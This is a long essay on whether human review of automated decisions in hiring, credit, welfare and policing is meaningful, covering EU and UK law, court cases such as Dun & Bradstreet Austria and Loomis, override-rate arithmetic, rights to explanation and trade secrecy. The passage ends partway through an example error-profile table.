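Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

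A stand-alone system that is on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if no one modifies them. A city that bought a benefits model in 2027 and didn't change it could therefore use it for more than two and a half years after the rules begin without meeting them.

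In the meantime, regulators can use the GDPR. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The French regulator CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026) traces the case to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Rijo's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that software deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 with no human review. Uber has appealed, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company's policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

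If the Dutch authority is right about the facts, the legal question is fairly easy, because nobody reviewed anything. It is harder when someone signed the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. So even when someone at the bank has signed, somebody still has to establish how far the score determined the result.

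### How review becomes a formality

Public employment offices in Poland began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. Critics attributed this to clerks' lack of time, fear of their supervisors and belief that the software was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the rules on what data it used should have been set by statute, and the government abolished the scheme in 2019.

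In Spain, police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a man who has abused his partner will attack her again. In an outside audit, the Eticas Foundation (2022) found that officers kept the software's rating in about 95 per cent of cases. They could raise a rating but not lower it. Prison staff in Catalonia use RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend, and these assessments affect decisions about leave and parole. The Spanish press has reported that staff departed from its result in 3.2 per cent of cases.

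ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that a system at the American health insurer Cigna compared diagnoses with a list of tests and treatments the company would pay for, and passed mismatches to company doctors for refusal. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too short to read a patient's file. A former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals in about ten seconds. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine procedures.

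Review can also be real for some people but nominal for others. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO disagrees in *Meaningful human involvement*, because it often saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

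One of the ICO's cases involves a tool that rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager was trained to review every candidate, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A successful candidate in the same round may well have had a meaningful review, so the candidates with most reason to want one are the least likely to get it.

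Surveys give a more favourable picture of human review. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Most employers in the ICO's recruitment study would presumably have said that they check outputs too. The assessment also reports that just 1 per cent of UK businesses handling digital data said they used automated decision-making in 2024, and attributes this low figure partly to organisations classifying their systems as decision support.

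### What an override rate can prove

These override rates look damning, but a low rate proves nothing by itself. With *a* again for the AI's accuracy, and *h* and *f* for the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer overrules, the override rate is

*r* = (1 − *a*)*h* + *af*

Very different reviewers can produce the same *r*:

| Reviewer | AI alone | *h* | *f* | Override rate | After review |
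|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 95% | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Overrules at random | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 90.5% |
| Misses most errors | 80% | 20% | 1.25% | 5% | 83% |

Officers keep 95 per cent of VioGén's ratings, but an inspector couldn't tell from that figure alone whether their review is meaningful. A high override rate is no more informative, since the system may be poor or the reviewer erratic.

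The rate becomes useful once someone has independently estimated the AI's accuracy. Because *af* can't be negative, *h* can be no larger than *r*/(1 − *a*). If 10 per cent of the Polish profiles were wrong, clerks who changed 0.58 per cent of them corrected at most 5.8 per cent of the errors, even if every change was an improvement. If 20 per cent of RisCanvi's assessments were wrong, staff who departed from them in 3.2 per cent of cases caught at most 16 per cent of the errors. These error rates are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to establish when nobody observes the outcomes of the decisions.

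Planting files with known answers measures *h* and *f* directly, but it takes large samples, and reviewers who know that the test runs in March will be more careful that month. A city would do better to plant a few files every week, and it must remove them before anyone sends a letter or visits a home because of one.

Review times can reveal files that nobody read, but a long review time doesn't prove that somebody read the file well, because an employee may leave it open while she has lunch. Averages also hide the pattern the ICO found. Suppose a hiring manager spends five minutes on each of 20 candidates rated green and three seconds on each of 80 rated red. She has barely looked at four-fifths of the candidates, but her average is still just over a minute. The organisation should report times separately for each rating and each outcome.

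Independent second judgements show how much the AI's output influences reviewers. Suppose reviewers who see the output agree with it in 97 per cent of cases. The organisation gives a random sample of 200 of the same files to equally qualified colleagues who haven't seen the output, and they agree with the AI on 80 per cent. Even with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, the difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that many reviewers accept answers they wouldn't have reached alone. That may be good if the AI is usually right, so somebody has to investigate the 40 files on which the colleagues and the AI disagree. This is much less work than investigating all 200, but it will miss any mistakes that the colleagues and the AI share.

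Under the ICO's 2019 guidance, decisions might count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate that they had genuinely assessed its outputs. An employer with good records could pass that test even if its reviewers very rarely overrode the system. Without records, it would have only the reviewers' word for what they did.

### What professionals did with discriminatory advice

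One of the main reasons for requiring human review is to prevent discrimination, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether it does. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. The recommendations came from either a generic system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. The researchers then held interviews and workshops with some participants, policymakers and experts on fair AI.

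The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their review did not prevent discrimination. When they used the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected the result. In the interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. They also needed more guidance on when to override a recommendation.

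These people do such work for a living, which makes the result harder to dismiss than one from paid online participants. No real job or loan depended on their choices, and an employee who expects to answer for a decision might look more carefully. But more care would not necessarily have helped, because discrimination is hard to see in a single file, and the legal tests in the table would not have let them compare many files.

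The result for the fair system suggests that the bank would do better to spend the money on correcting the model. Correcting it reduces discrimination in every later decision, without depending on each loan officer to notice the model's bias. The bank would still need to check the officers, since a fair recommendation did not stop them from acting on their own biases.

### Green's case against oversight rules

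Ben Green drew a more radical conclusion from earlier evidence in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), his review of 41 policies. He finds that experiments don't support the assumption behind these policies that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and asking for explanations or "meaningful" involvement doesn't reliably fix this.

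Green thinks these policies are harmful, not just ineffective. A government agency that wants to introduce a controversial algorithm can point to the human reviewer as the safeguard, which removes critics' strongest objection. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the reviewer, who formally had the final say but had little chance of spotting the error. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green as saying that such policies create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability".

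Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it. The agency could no longer answer doubts about the algorithm simply by adding a person to the process.

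Amsterdam did part of what Green proposes when it tested Smart Check before adopting it, but elected councillors learned of the project only shortly before the pilot. Green's proposal would have required the city to persuade them first. It would also have required evidence about the employee who checks each flag, because a model's good performance doesn't show that the employee clears the right ones.

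### Replies to Green

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that some review works, on tasks where people were better than the AI. This counts against a blanket claim that humans can't oversee algorithms, but hardly against Green's remedy, because an agency whose reviewers are better than the AI could produce the evidence he wants.

Others reply that catching errors is only one of the reviewer's jobs. Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that Rebecca Crootof and colleagues found that people are there for different purposes. They may slow a process down, justify its results, answer for them, or deal with the people affected. A benefit applicant may want someone to listen to her even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. This is a fair defence of keeping people involved, but it means an agency should tell the public which job its reviewers do. If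 they are there to listen, the agency can't cite them as proof that the algorithm's errors are under control.

UK law now gives employers an option that Green's critique doesn't cover. The ICO tells them either to review every candidate properly or to admit that the decision is automated and apply the safeguards for automated decisions. Employers who admit this no longer need a reviewer to click through rejections, and candidates gain rights they would not have had if the employer had passed the decision off as one made by a person. Whether this is a good arrangement depends on how well the safeguards work. Employers using high-risk systems in the EU will not have the same choice, because the AI Act will require human oversight whether or not the GDPR treats the decision as solely automated.

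Another response is to keep the oversight rules but test whether organisations comply with them. Langer and colleagues, who contrasted checklists with experiments on real reviewers, point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. An organisation can always explain afterwards why its arrangement was the best possible. European standards bodies are still working on the details, and Orrick says the postponement to 2027 was partly due to the difficulty of producing technical standards.

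Experiments take expertise that a small company doesn't have, and a result from one office may not hold in another, or after the next software update. There may also be no agreed right answer to test fairness against. Langer and colleagues suggest, as one option, starting with a checklist and adding an experiment if the results aren't clear enough. For high-stakes decisions, unclear results seem the wrong basis for adding an experiment, because a city can get a clear result on a checklist while its reviewers miss most of the errors. It would be safer to decide which systems need an experiment based on the stakes.

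Compliance testing also leaves open when the evidence must exist. Green wants it before adoption, but some of it can only come from use, since reviewers who are alert in a two-week trial may be bored after a year. An agency could first have reviewers work through past cases with known outcomes, using the AI's recommendations, so that no applicant bears the risk. It could then approve the system for a limited period and repeat the test with planted errors once the work has become routine. A supplier could run some of the first test for several cities together, which would reduce the cost for small ones.

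The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights moved some way towards Green's position in a report of 14 September 2026, which concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". According to Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. That goes further than the ICO's draft, whose criteria don't include independence from the output. Taken literally, the committee's standard would favour procedures in which reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Crick adds that reviewers also need permission and practical power to act on their view in the time available.

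According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee wants ministers to use their existing powers under the UK GDPR to write the point about the human in the loop into law. It also proposes that AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights should need approval from an independent body before anyone supplies or uses them, and that this body should be able to order their withdrawal. Prior approval resembles Green's reversed burden of proof, but a regulator would decide instead of the public or its elected representatives. The proposal as summarised also doesn't require evidence that human reviewers catch errors. The recommendations are not law. The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026, according to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026).

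## What a person needs to challenge a decision

A reviewer can meet every legal test of meaningful involvement and still get a case wrong. It is then up to the affected person to object, but she usually knows less about the decision than anyone else involved.

### The steps of a challenge

Suppose the city has investigated the benefit applicant whose application scored 0.61 and refused her benefit. To get the refusal overturned, she needs different information at each step.

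| Step | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| Learn that the city used AI | That a model scored her application, and what the score led to |
| Learn what counted | The data the city held about her, its criteria, and which of them raised the score |
| Find an error of fact | Her own record, to compare with her documents |
| Find an error of inference | What the city took each fact to indicate |
| Find an error of policy | Why the city uses a criterion at all, and how it affects other people |
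| Reach someone who can change the result | Where to object, by when, and who has the authority to reverse the decision |

She only has to find one of the three kinds of error. But if she doesn't know a model was used, she won't think to ask what it did. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people that they are subject to one, but not until December 2027.

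Factual errors are the easiest to find. If the city shows the applicant the record it used, she can see that the address is out of date, even if she knows nothing about the model.

An error of inference is harder to find because every fact in the file may be right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a hospital model that rates a vegan patient at high risk of chronic fatigue. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue, so the prediction makes sense for most vegans. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To object, he has to know that his diet raised the score and why diet would affect his risk of fatigue.

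In an error of policy, the rule itself is wrong. If the city counts a recent change of address against every applicant, the applicant may object that this penalises people who have fled a violent partner. To prove it, she usually needs figures about other people, which she can't collect on her own.

Whom a person must reach to challenge a decision depends on the error. A caseworker can correct an address and run the model again, but probably can't remove a criterion. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) recommends that whoever hears a challenge be guaranteed access to the information needed to decide it, including material about the model, and be required to respond to substantial points. Whether that person judges well depends on the same things as any other human review.

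The applicant shouldn't have to prove her whole case before anyone looks at it. Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn the decision. They think an explanation should give her at least enough to start a review, which means enough to show a serious possibility of error. That seems right, because the city holds most of the evidence she would need to overturn the decision.

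### Why anyone owes her an explanation

In *The right to explanation*, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation, and that it isn't enough for auditors to look for errors while organisations keep their reasons private. She bases this right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests within an institution. People exercise it when they have a say in the rules, plan their lives to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. They can't do this well without knowing the rules. This matters most when people can't realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, such as a welfare office or, for many people, a lender.

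Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important and widely shared interest from a real threat. It must also protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that a right to explanations meets these conditions.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh concludes that people need both evidence that something went wrong and a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for thinking it appropriate. She considers the case of Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whom several employers rejected for low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh asks what would have happened if Behm's father hadn't been a lawyer. Behm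 would probably have had the same evidence and not known what it meant.

The most serious objection is cost. A simple explanation may leave out what the applicant needs, while a complete one may be too complicated for her to use. Tailoring an explanation to each person would be expensive for the city. Vredenburgh replies that decision-makers need only explain their rules in general terms, and that people should have free expert help in using the explanation, much as caseworkers help people deal with a welfare office.

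People can sometimes challenge a decision if they know the system's general method, even without learning how it handled their own case. An Australian system that sent people notices of welfare debts assumed that they had earned their yearly income evenly through the year, which produced false debts for people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised this method, people could correct their debts.

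A general description of the rules can help expose an error in the method, but it won't show an applicant that the city has her old address. She also needs her own record, which is usually cheap to provide. The free experts are the expensive part of the proposal, and without them the objection keeps much of its original force. Karlan and Kugelberg reject the conclusion altogether in *No right to an explanation*. They argue that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation, including an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision. Huang and Grote reply to such critics that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models as safe, give individuals no role.

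### Two European cases about credit scores

The EU's Court of Justice has come close to recognising such a right in law. Its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023 concerned a woman in Germany who was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. It also argued that the lender, not the agency, had made the decision. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it (see the previous section). If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, SCHUFA would have owed the woman no explanation, and the lender couldn't have explained the score because it didn't know how it worked.

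The judgment left open how much such an agency has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as Article 15 of the GDPR requires. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret meant it didn't have to disclose any more. It had told CK little except her score and the fact that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled that the company had broken the law. The company disclosed nothing more, but the City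 of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

CK then challenged the city's decision in Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to list what the company had to disclose. His list included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. He also included the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. She had good reason to check it, because the score the company had shown her indicated very good credit, yet the actual assessment had judged her unable to pay €10 a month.

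The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. The Court held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The company must explain them concisely and in a form she can understand, because the explanation's main purpose is to let her express her view and contest the decision. She must be able to tell which of her data the company used and how. The company can't refuse to explain on the ground that its calculations are complex.

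The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The company also had to explain why the result it had shown her differed from the one it had used. A separate part of Article 15 gives CK access to her data so that she can check whether they are correct.

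A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the national court has to decide the dispute itself.

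The ruling makes explanations more useful to ordinary people, but it doesn't give them a way to check whether an explanation is true. CK would learn little from a formula alone, yet the expert considered it part of the minimum needed to verify what the company said. CK may have to rely on a judge or an official to check the company's account. She also waited more than five years after winning in 2019 to learn what she was entitled to, and few people would persist that long over a €10 phone contract.

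### Must a person be able to verify a score?

Two American courts answered this question differently under the constitutional guarantee of due process. In Houston, the school district used a system from the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS kept its method secret. The teachers' expert had limited access to the software during the lawsuit but couldn't reproduce the scores, and the district didn't check them. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct one person's score without rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would be expensive and might change other teachers' scores.

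In May 2017, in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct. He rejected their separate claim that the system was too irrational to use. He accepted that SAS could keep its algorithm secret, but he reasoned that if an agency can't give people a fair procedure while using a secret algorithm, it should stop using the algorithm for such decisions. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

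A year earlier, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had allowed judges to consider risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from the police and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. The company that made the tool didn't disclose how it weighed its factors. The Supreme Court held that Loomis could still check the information used to calculate his score, because it came from public records and his own answers. It required future reports to warn judges about the tool's secrecy and other limits, and it barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

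The two cases differ partly because a teacher in Houston could lose her job over her score, while the judge in Wisconsin said he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. But the courts also disagreed about what a person must be able to check. Loomis could find a factual error, but not a mistake in the calculation or a weight that made no sense in his case.

The Houston approach is more convincing when a score affects the outcome. Wisconsin's restrictions would be a good answer if judges could follow them, but the court also let judges use the score to help decide whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community. If a judge decides that the offender can't be, the usual result is prison. The European approach, where an authority or a court sees the secret material, gives the person less control than the Houston judge wanted. It is still better than letting the person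 verify only the inputs, provided that the authority or court tests the calculation.

### Decisions with a human in them

The right that CK won covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. The affected person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, but not critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

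Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, at least formally. *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Digital Omnibus on AI left the Act's general starting date unchanged except for provisions with dates of their own. The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

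Hardly anyone can rely on the right to an explanation yet. The Act's rules defining which systems are high-risk have been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts unmodified older systems, and this exemption covers deployers. Read literally, it blocks requests for an explanation about any system in use today, at least until December 2027. An applicant could argue that the exemption was meant for technical requirements and not for her right to an explanation, but the wording doesn't make that distinction.

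The omnibus did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The UK's looser version requires organisations to inform people about significant decisions, let them make representations and challenge the decision, and provide human intervention, according to the government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. British courts may take the Dun & Bradstreet judgment into account but don't have to follow it, so the duty to inform could come to require less in the UK than in the EU.

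### A refused loan in numbers

The Court's suggestion that companies could describe the effect of different data is close to what computer scientists call a counterfactual explanation. It states a change to the person's data that would have changed the result. Suppose that a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and approves anyone with at least 50 points:

score = 2 × income − debt + 3 × years in job − 12 if the applicant lives in a certain district

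An applicant earns €32,000 a year, owes €14,000, has been in her job for two years and lives in the district. With income and debt in thousands of euros, her score is 64 − 14 + 6 − 12 = 44, so the bank refuses the loan. It tells her it would have approved the loan if her income had been €35,000.

She doesn't need the formula to understand this. If she already earns €36,000, she knows that the bank's record is wrong. Otherwise she has a target for her next application. But several other changes would also have been enough:

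| Change to her file | Score |
|---|---|
| Income of €35,000 | 50 |
| Debt of €8,000 | 50 |
| Four years in the job | 50 |
| Income of €33,000 and debt of €10,000 | 50 |
| Address outside the district | 56 |

Paying off €6,000 of debt might be easier for her than getting a raise, but the bank's explanation doesn't mention that option. The advice it does give may not work, because if she moves to a new job that pays €35,000, she loses the 6 points for her two years in the old one and scores 44 again. This problem arises because counterfactuals usually treat each fact as if it could change on its own. Huang and Grote cite earlier work on it by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues.

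A true counterfactual can also fail to reveal an error. Suppose the applicant has repaid half her debt but the bank hasn't updated its record. Her correct score is 51, so the bank should have approved the loan, but she can't discover this from a statement about income. Huang and Grote discuss a similar case, in which a bank refuses a mortgage because of a mistaken debt-to-income ratio. They conclude that the bank would do better to ask applicants to confirm its record.

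The explanation also conceals that the bank refused her the loan solely because of her address. Even if she knew this, she couldn't tell whether the bank was justified in counting her address. The district might have more defaults, be home mainly to an ethnic minority, or both. To challenge the criterion, she needs the bank's reasons for using it, which Vredenburgh's normative explanation would supply.

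Banks have little incentive to tell a rejected loan applicant which counterfactual would most help her challenge the decision. Huang and Grote argue that she should be able to use any counterfactual that depends on a forbidden or irrelevant criterion, even if a smaller change would also have got her the loan. But the bank would have to check many counterfactuals, because characteristics can matter in combination. A model might reject a Black woman but accept her if both her race and sex were different, even though changing only one would make no difference. Three such yes-or-no characteristics produce seven combinations to check, and ten produce 1,023.

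Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The loan applicant could ask about her address, and the answer would give her grounds for a review. They limit the questions because repeated ones can reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model. This is more realistic than asking the bank to guess what she suspects, but she has to suspect the right thing, and the bank has to pay for the case workers. Huang and Grote also exclude decisions in which a human uses the model's output. In those cases, she would need to question the human as well.

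### What affected people ask

*Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) examines what people want to know about an AI system by letting them ask questions, whereas designers of explanations often guess. The researchers interviewed 24 people, half about an algorithm that predicts job seekers' chances of employment and half about a health wristband for older people. Participants had to decide whether to adopt the system. A researcher answered their questions in two 15-minute periods, and in the second they also had a list of questions that experts ask about AI.

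| Subject | Questions |
|---|---|
| How the system works, including its errors and limits | 187 |
| How people would use it | 89 |
| Why and how an organisation would introduce it | 69 |
| The data | 43 |

Many of the questions in the first row came up only after participants had seen the experts' list, so the result is less impressive than it looks. On their own, participants asked about things that technical explanations tend to leave out, such as what the system was for and how it would affect conversations between job seekers and counsellors. One asked what options there were for correction. People who saw high risks asked about the intentions behind the system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it operated. This supports Vredenburgh's view that people need reasons as well as mechanisms.

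The answers made nine participants more confident in their decision, but only four felt that they understood the system better, and six felt that they understood it less. Feeling less informed may be a good sign if someone has just discovered how much they didn't know. Greater confidence without greater understanding is more worrying, because an applicant who is reassured by an explanation may drop a good case.

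The study gives limited evidence about how people challenge decisions, because none of its participants had received one. Half of those who considered the employment algorithm were personnel counsellors, who would use such a tool on others. Someone who has just lost a benefit might ask less about the system's purpose and more about their own file.

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (*Two Means to an End Goal*, 2025) asked 14 experts on AI regulation and design what a person needs to challenge a decision, using a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud as the example. The experts distinguished challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones. A benefit applicant whose address is recorded wrongly can complain individually. If she objects to the criterion used to decide her case, she would do better to join other applicants, because together they can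 show a pattern. The Houston teachers sued through their union, whereas CK spent years on a case about her own score.

### How often challenges succeed

Figures on challenges to AI-assisted decisions are scarce, and success rates are easy to misread. The health policy organisation KFF has published some of the best related figures, on refusals by the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans for older and disabled Americans. In 2023 these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and 81.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures don't show which refusals involved AI.

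The figures don't prove that the appeals system works, as an insurer could claim, or that most refusals are wrong, as a critic could claim. Successful appeals amount to just under 10 per cent of all refusals (0.117 × 0.817). The share of refusals that were wrong would be about 10 per cent if every unappealed refusal was right, but more than 80 per cent if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. Some appeals also succeed because a doctor sends in a missing document, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake.

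To narrow the range, someone would have to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting changes to the rules. The register would be much more useful if it also gave the number of people who received an adverse decision, how many of them learned that AI was involved, and whether each successful challenge exposed an error of fact, inference or policy. A city that kept correcting the same kind of error could then fix its data or model for everyone, including people who never appealed.

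## Trade secrets, gaming and who may see what

Organisations that won't explain a decision usually give one of four reasons: the method is a trade secret, people would game the criteria, an explanation would expose someone else's data, or disclosure would endanger security. Each can justify keeping certain facts from certain people, but organisations often use them to withhold much more.

### When secrecy is justified

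EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, adds that this protection can last forever, but that the law can require a company to disclose its secrets to authorities and courts in the public interest. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to withhold a method from an inspector, although it is a reason to withhold it from competitors.

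The usual argument for trade secrets is that companies wouldn't invest in new products if rivals could copy them at once. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept this argument where a company sells a ready-made system in a competitive market. If a city builds its own model, or pays a supplier to build one, the public has already paid for development. Rivals can also take most products apart to learn how they work, which limits how long a secret lasts. They can't do this with a benefits model, because they see at most a few scattered decisions.

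Gaming means making yourself look more eligible than you are. Cofone and Strandburg argue that disclosure seriously increases it only if four conditions hold:

1. The criterion is an imperfect stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know.
2. People can change the fact that the criterion measures.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change improves their result without making them more eligible.

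Age fails the second condition, so a city can safely disclose that its model uses age. Cofone and Strandburg also imagine a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. If it asks for five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, hardly anyone will fake that to get the job. If it asks for ten hours in total, many people could, but ten hours is a bad measure of devotion anyway. An accurate criterion is usually hard to game, and the best remedy for a gameable one is often to replace it. An applicant who learns that the city has her old address and corrects it is not gaming the model.

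In some cases, though, security is a sound reason for secrecy. If the police identify gang members by watching who visits their hideout, the method stops working once the gang finds out and moves. According to *Minister van Justitie*, a report on the Dutch technology site Tweakers, the justice minister Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius argued that registering an algorithm could in exceptional cases undermine a criminal investigation. That risk justifies hiding the signals the police look for, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that they use an algorithm at all.

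Other people's privacy matters when an explanation relies on comparisons, though it is no reason to refuse an applicant her own record. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the expert wanted CK to see other people's scores from before and after hers. An organisation can often protect their privacy by removing names or publishing totals, although a total for a group of four may still identify its members.

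### Why the organisation shouldn't decide alone

In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) that knows more and has its own interests. Cofone and Strandburg treat the public as the principal and the organisation that makes the decisions as its agent. This applies to private lenders and employers too, because anti-discrimination laws give them duties to the public.

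An organisation's interests can affect both how it designs a system and what it discloses about it. During design, it may neglect errors that harm other people and concentrate on those it gets blamed for. For example, the public notices when a defendant commits a crime after release, but rarely when a court detains someone unnecessarily. Later, the organisation has a reason to hide the system's poor results. It can't openly give that reason, so it cites trade secrets or the risk of gaming instead. Those concerns may be genuine, but outsiders can't tell from the claim alone.

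Cofone and Strandburg therefore look for a warning sign that outsiders can see without opening the model. They use an error profile, which gives the rate of each kind of error for the whole population and for each important group. One kind of error treats people worse than they deserve, and the other treats them better. The test works in four steps:

1. The organisation publishes the error profile, how it estimated the figures, and how often each group gets each outcome. These totals reveal nothing that a cheat or a competitor could use.
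2. Outsiders look for suspicious patterns. Both kinds of error may be common, or one may be far more common than the other for no good reason. One group may suffer more errors overall, or errors may tend to harm one group and favour another.
3. Such a pattern creates a presumption that the organisation has put its own interests first. It now has to justify the pattern.
4. If it can't, it must disclose more, possibly in stages and to a limited audience.

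An imbalance between the two kinds of error can be justified. Criminal courts would rather acquit ten guilty people than convict one innocent person, and wrongly refusing a family food aid does more harm than wrongly granting it. But a welfare office that refuses many eligible people and rarely pays an ineligible one may be protecting its budget. If the errors show that an organisation already approves many people who don't qualify, it can't convincingly claim that it keeps its criteria secret to stop such people getting through.

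If errors are rare in every group, no presumption arises. The company's trade secret claim is then strongest, because it has probably invested a lot in the system.

### A profile that would trigger the test

Suppose a city's model checks 1,000 applications from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with nothing wrong | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 45 (5%) | 90 (10%) |
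| Applications with a problem | 100 | 100 |
| Missed | 55 (55%) | 10 (10%) |
| All errors | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| All flags | 90 | 180 |

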